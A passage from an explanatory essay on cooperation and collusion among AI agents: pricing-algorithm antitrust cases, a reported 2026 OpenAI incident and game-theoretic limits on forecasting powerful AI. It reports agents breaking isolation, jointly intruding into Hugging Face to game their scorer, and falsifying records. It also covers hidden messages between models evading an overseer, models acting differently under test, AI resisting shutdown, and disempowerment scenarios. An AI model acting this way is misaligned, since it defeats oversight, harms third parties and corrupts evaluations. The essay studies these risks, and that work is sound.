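In April 2026 CADE announced a settlement in which the vendor acknowledged its involvement in the conduct, agreed to keep competing clients' prices and strategies separate, and gave CADE access to its software. CADE has not ruled on whether stations colluded. As Oliveira Neto points out, the settlement did not require the vendor to redesign the algorithm, which suggests that CADE was more concerned about information flow and control over prices than about automation itself.

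A lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 makes stronger claims about Kalibrate, another vendor of petrol pricing software. Rico reports that the plaintiffs describe a tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices at the same time. Kalibrate denies the allegations. If such a tool exists, its designers built in the coordination, so the software did not have to learn it.

Cases without a common vendor are harder to judge. Brazil is investigating nearly identical fares at two airlines, GOL and LATAM, which say they set prices independently. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority closed a two-year inquiry into airline pricing algorithms without finding that they had produced collusive outcomes.

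### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Language-model agents have also coordinated outside experiments on cooperation. In one incident, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, investigators could read what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

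OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to find a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the intrusion seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents divided the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, though they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

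Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This looks like a contribution to a public good. However, an agent with an impossible task had little to lose. An agent with a 1% chance of passing, for example, could sacrifice at most that 1%. Agents that recruited others for these experiments also looked for ones that had little of their budget left. The incident is therefore better evidence of cooperation among agents with little to lose than among agents with a lot to lose.

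Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during one period of the intrusion quickly joined in. This figure covers only agents that had already found the board, so it may not hold for all of OpenAI's agents. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. As with pricing agents, the reasons these agents wrote down may not be what caused their behaviour.

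The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their operator's wishes, even when the operator has tried to keep them apart. This would count as collusion under Hammond and colleagues' classification. The agents came from more than one model, so the coordination did not depend on them all being copies of the same system.

This case shows much less about agents whose interests conflict. All of these agents worked for OpenAI, faced the same kind of scorer and stood to gain from the same discovery. One agent's success did not reduce another's reward, though it would if they were bargaining over a price. The same models might refuse to help each other, or exploit each other, if they served rival owners or had trained on rewards that set them against each other.

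It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. The coordination took place during an evaluation, and the agents could have acquired their readiness to help one another from human text, from training to be helpful or from rewards for completing tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has called for investigations into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained records that the agents had falsified on a small scale.

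### Agents with different owners

Agents that buy, sell or negotiate for different owners are closer to the players in a social dilemma, since a better deal for one owner can be a worse deal for the other. Rival sellers' repricing tools already interact in this way, but they only set prices. Language-model agents can also make promises, request information and propose terms, so they have more ways to cooperate and to deceive. Lee's simulated market combined models from four vendors, but one researcher gave them all the same instructions, and no real owner could lose money.

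A high rate of completed deals would be weak evidence that real trading agents cooperate well, because an agent that accepts every offer also completes many deals. Observers would need to know what each owner gained compared with its best alternative, and whether the deals harmed anyone else. To attribute the result to reinforcement learning, observers would also need to know how the agents were trained. Companies usually keep this information private, as the makers of petrol pricing software do.

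## What carries over to powerful AI systems dealing with humans

None of these studies put a highly capable AI system with goals of its own into a lasting conflict with people. Predictions about such a conflict are inferences from simpler cases. They depend on the assumptions that the agents learned the behaviour researchers attribute to them, and that they did so because of their incentives or learning method rather than a detail of the set-up. They also depend on later AI systems learning in a similar way, and on those systems' dealings with people resembling the game in the respects that produced the behaviour.

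Researchers can test how an agent behaves and why in the laboratory, and some well-known results have proved weaker than they first appeared. Pricing agents seemed to deter undercutting, but most could have earned more by abandoning their learned policies. The proof that Q-learners reach the Pavlov strategy assumes suitable starting values and a shared Q-table. Researchers can get only indirect evidence about how future systems will learn and interact with people.

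### Whether today's experiments are informative

Supporters of this research argue that some of today's learning methods may still be in use when much more powerful systems arrive, in which case the experiments would apply directly to those systems. If the methods change, they argue, the experiments may still lay the groundwork for studying how advanced systems fail to cooperate.

Recent work gives the first reason some support. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet really transferred opponent shaping to language-model agents. By the end of that year, two groups had trained small language models with shaping methods. Independent learning also led to mutual defection in language models with billions of parameters, as it had in far smaller agents in 2017. The second reason supports doing the research, but it gives no grounds for believing that a particular result will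 hold for later systems.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch was less favourable. Around 2020, he scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 for educational value, while interpretability research received 8 for helpfulness. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He gave the low score because he expects companies to use the research mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which could themselves endanger people. In his view, the educational value comes from seeing how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

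These scores measure the benefit of doing more research, not whether the findings carry over. A finding could hold for powerful systems and still help companies building fleets of agents more than it helps people trying to make those agents safe.

Critch thinks the most helpful projects are those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because conflict between fleets of AI systems could harm bystanders. But the same skill could help machines cooperate "at the exclusion of humans", who might gradually lose influence to systems that cooperate better and faster. It could also let AI systems collude when one is supposed to check another, although Hammond and colleagues note that most work on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings.

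### The experimenter chose the reward

In a game experiment, the researcher writes the payoff table and can usually assume that training pushes the agent towards higher payoffs. A developer also chooses the rewards for a powerful AI system, but the system may come to pursue something else. An outside observer then doesn't know the system's actual payoffs. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the system. If exploiting a cooperative person is worth 5, it has a reason to defect, but if exploitation is worth 2, it does best to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. Systems with these different payoffs could behave identically until they had an opportunity to exploit someone.

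Unlike a tabular Q-learner, a language model can infer that it is in an experiment, so its behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in deployment. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations will stay informative about deployment only if they allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

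Suppose that 10% of systems would exploit people once deployed. The exploiters recognise a test four times out of five and cooperate only when they do, while the other systems always cooperate. A system that passes the test still has about an 8% chance of being an exploiter, so the developer learns very little from the result.

### People learn differently and can't start again

Many results on opponent shaping, including those for LOLA and DUOS, depend on a co-player that adjusts its policy step by step. People don't learn this way. They can reason about a partner's motives, ask others for advice, or refuse to deal with someone after a single betrayal, so these methods might not work on them.

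There is better evidence for the broader worry that an AI system could learn to steer people. Koster and colleagues trained an AI manager on simulated players, and it changed how real people behaved. A developer could use the same procedure to train a manager with a selfish reward.

AI systems can also practise more than the people they deal with. A small language model learned to deceive a much larger one after many games against a frozen copy of it, which couldn't learn from its losses. A person negotiating with an AI system could be in a similar position, because the system may have practised on thousands of simulated people, whereas the person can't replay a negotiation that went badly. People can partly make up for this by sharing their experiences and relying on regulators or professional advisers, but most experiments leave out such help.

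### Agents that can read or copy one another

Two AI agents may run on the same model, which gives them a reason to cooperate that two strangers lack. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent facing a near-copy of itself may conclude that both will make the same choice, and that it is therefore choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

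Suppose the agent thinks its co-player will match its choice with probability p, whichever choice it makes. In the 5/3/1/0 game, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the co-player's. If AI agents do reason this way, they could cooperate with one another without the threat of retaliation. They would have less reason to cooperate this way with people, whose choices are less closely tied to theirs.

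Similar agents may also find it easier to communicate secretly. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model tried to hide a message to another in ordinary text while an equally capable model acted as overseer. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, without any training for the task. Success rates rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Both models are old, so these figures are only a historical baseline.

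### Rare decisions with high stakes

Agents in the experiments learn by making mistakes, often over thousands of rounds. But people and AI systems may face some decisions only once, such as whether to give a system control of critical infrastructure.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale, lists several reasons why intelligent agents might fight when both would gain from an agreement. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, especially if each has a reason to exaggerate its own. They may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may make threats that can't both succeed. They may also punish an attack that never happened. The group's example is the near-miss involving Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who had to judge whether a reported missile launch was real. Players in a repeated game can recover from a false alarm if their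 punishments are mild, but they could not recover from a nuclear exchange.

Commitment is especially difficult when the balance of power is changing. Drawing on research about war, Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the other party may prefer to act while it still can. Most experiments don't test this because they keep the payoffs fixed and give the players equal power throughout.

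High-stakes uses also require more reliability than experiments can show. Critch considers an operation performed a million times, where a single failure would be catastrophic. For even a 55% chance of no failures, each operation would have to be about 99.99994% safe. If tests were independent and closely matched real use, researchers would need about five million of them without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence, while many studies of learned cooperation use ten or twenty training runs.

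### Disagreement about what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but real negotiations often have several, and the parties may sincerely disagree about which is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with the following game.

| | Co-player chooses B | Co-player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
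| Agent chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by defecting, because a player who fails to match the other gets nothing. Choosing B together gives the highest total payoff, while choosing S together is best for the worse-off player. If both players can see the same coin toss and let it decide, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of payoffs, another common standard of fairness. An agent trained to maximise the total will choose B, and an agent trained to help the worse-off player will choose S. If they meet, both get zero, although each is following a reasonable principle.

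LOLA agents had this problem without being given any principle. Different training runs settled on different outcomes, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. Separately trained LOLA agents did not have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma.

Stastny and colleagues also tested agents in a version of the Coin Game. The players had to collect some coins together, and these coins benefited one player more than the other. The agents cooperated according to a given standard and punished departures from it. The table shows their scores, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by either standard.

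| One player's standard | Other player: highest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement was very harmful in one arrangement (0.12) but harmless when the players swapped standards (0.92), probably because the shared coins favour one player. The players clash if each holds the standard that benefits itself, but both give way if each holds the standard that benefits the other. This matters because people, firms and AI systems may tend to favour the standards that benefit them.

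Flexible agents avoided most of the loss, but an agent that accepts either standard of fairness will follow whichever one a stubborn co-player insists on. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability is general in games of this kind. Their agents accurately knew each other's rewards. People and AI systems may not, which would make it harder to tell a different view of fairness from an attempt to take more. Even with this knowledge, some of the agents punished co-players that were only following another standard.

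The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful, but it argues that researchers can't leave cooperation problems entirely to them. Developers may lose control of an early system before it can help, and well-behaved early systems will still have to bargain over the design of their successors. Competition may also leave too little time. These are good reasons to start early, but they don't show that serious bargaining failures are likely.

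### When one side is much stronger

Reciprocity works because each side can make the other worse off. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another, but they took a larger share from partners that never punished them. A person dealing with a very powerful AI system might be such a partner.

A small extension of the grim-trigger calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose the stronger side gains 2 by breaking an arrangement once, and the weaker side's punishment then costs it L in every later round. The punishment costs γL/(1 − γ) in total, so keeping the arrangement pays only if

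γ ≥ 2 / (2 + L)

| Cost of punishment per round (L) | Lowest γ that sustains cooperation | Average length of relationship needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 101 rounds |
| 0 | none | none is long enough |

The last column treats γ as the chance that the relationship continues after each round. When L is 2, the threshold is the same as for grim trigger in the 5/3/1/0 game. As L shrinks, the stronger side needs to expect a longer relationship, and when L is zero, no amount of patience is enough. The gain from breaking the arrangement may also grow with power. If the gain were 20 instead of 2, an L of 0.2 would require a γ of about 0.99. The numbers are invented, so the table shows how the threshold moves but not where any real AI system stands.

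Some experimental evidence suggests that unequal power undermines cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied groups of language models that shared a resource, and gave some agents more power than others. It reports that the groups' survival rate fell by 34.5% in the mildest version and by 72.7% in a stronger one. The rate fell by 87.3% when misrepresentation was added to the stronger version. However, power didn't lead every model to take far more than its share, as one Gemini model took only 8.3% too much when it was in charge. All the participants were language models, so the study doesn't show how such models would treat people.

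Mohseni models when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, an AI system and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources, which AI makes more productive. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people, they need a quarter of the stock to match their earlier standard of living. An AI that doesn't care about people can gain from giving them that much only if losing their help would reduce its output by more than a quarter. If it no longer needs their help, it can gain from sharing only if people could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce.

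Even when such a deal is possible, people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if negotiations failed. That could be less than they had before AI, so both sides could accept a peaceful agreement that leaves people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove that people lose their leverage as AI improves. If AI systems continue to depend on human work, or if people can still impose large costs on them, the pessimistic conclusion doesn't follow. Mohseni also cites Barnett's (2024) contrary argument that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. That might prevent deliberate attacks, but it wouldn't stop the AI from taking resources that people need.

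### Law, rivals and trained values

The calculation above includes only punishment by the weaker side. In human societies, a weak person can often rely on a court. Suppose a court detects half of all violations and takes 4 from each violator it catches. The expected penalty is then 2, which cancels the gain from breaking the arrangement, however weak the victim is.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal solution to a prisoner's dilemma between AI companies and AI systems roughly as capable as people. They argue that under current law, a company has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain a system with the wrong goals, and the system has a strong incentive to resist, so each side does best to disempower the other first. Threatening the system with further penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

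A single peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side destroyed or disempowered the other, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI systems could then make many small deals that courts could enforce, such as trading computing power for medical research. Each side would have a growing stream of future trade to lose by attacking, which raises L.

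This requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI becomes better at every task, because AI labour may be too valuable to use on tasks that people can do. But Mohseni cites an exception from the economics writer Noah Smith: if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be profitable to starve people and use their resources to make more AI. The courts would also have to remain strong enough to enforce judgments against AI systems. According to Mohseni, Salib and Goldstein leave the most capable systems out of their argument, and those systems might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

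Competition between AI systems could also protect people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) first assumes that a government can force a superintelligent system to cooperate, then considers people who can't punish the system but can move to a rival. If the first system steals from them, they leave forever, and it loses their future business. The threat of leaving deters only thefts large enough to make moving worthwhile. It also fails if the systems collude instead of competing for people, as sellers sometimes do.

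Other powerful agents might have their own reasons to punish unfairness. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) models agents of unequal power that can read each other's decision rules. In this model, agents that reward fairness and punish greed do well, while those that always defect miss the benefits of cooperation. A powerful AI might therefore treat people fairly to keep the cooperation of other AI systems. This depends on the agents reading one another accurately, and on the others caring how a powerful agent treats weaker ones.

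Trained values could keep an AI cooperative even when nobody can punish it. In the 5/3/1/0 game, an AI will cooperate with a cooperative person if it values the person's payoff at least two-thirds as much as its own. If its gain from exploitation rises from 2 to 20 while the person's loss stays at 3, it must value the person's payoff almost 7 times as much as its own, and for a gain of 200, about 67 times as much. Mohseni proves a similar result for AI systems with insatiable goals, whose alignment must approach perfect as their capability grows. An AI with easily satisfied goals would not need such close alignment.

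Values can also change as developers modify and replace systems. In Mohseni's model, if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned systems last only while someone reliably penalises those variants. Developers could do this by retiring misaligned systems, and customers by switching to a competitor. Trained values would reduce the need to punish each violation, but someone would still have to detect misaligned systems and have the power to remove them.

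### Existence proofs, tendencies and forecasts

How far a result carries over depends on the kind of claim it supports. An existence proof shows that something can happen, and one well-checked experiment may be enough. The small language model that lied to a larger one proved that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this kind of exploitation. Cicero's games proved that an agent can deceive even when its developers have tried to make it honest. Researchers must still establish what the agent learned, for example by searching for the best response to its policy. An existence proof is more useful as a warning than as reassurance, because a single case of exploitation refutes the claim that a training method always prevents it, but showing that a method is safe takes more than one case of cooperation.

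A claim about a tendency, meaning what usually happens under stated conditions, needs evidence from repeated training runs, several algorithms and payoff tables, unfamiliar partners, and replication by other teams. Much of this evidence exists for the finding that independent learners often defect in the prisoner's dilemma, although some Q-learners are exceptions. Claims about human partners also need experiments with people, preferably over months and with more at stake than a few dollars. Field data can show whether a pattern occurs outside the laboratory, but seldom whether reinforcement learning caused it.

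To forecast how powerful AI will behave, researchers need evidence that a tendency persists as systems change. They could train a series of increasingly capable models in the same way, vary how much power their co-players have, and check whether the trend predicts the next model's behaviour. Some of the tests should be hard for the models to recognise as tests. Formal models such as Mohseni's can show what would follow if people lost their leverage, but game experiments can't show whether people will lose it, because that depends on the economy, the law and the control of computing power.
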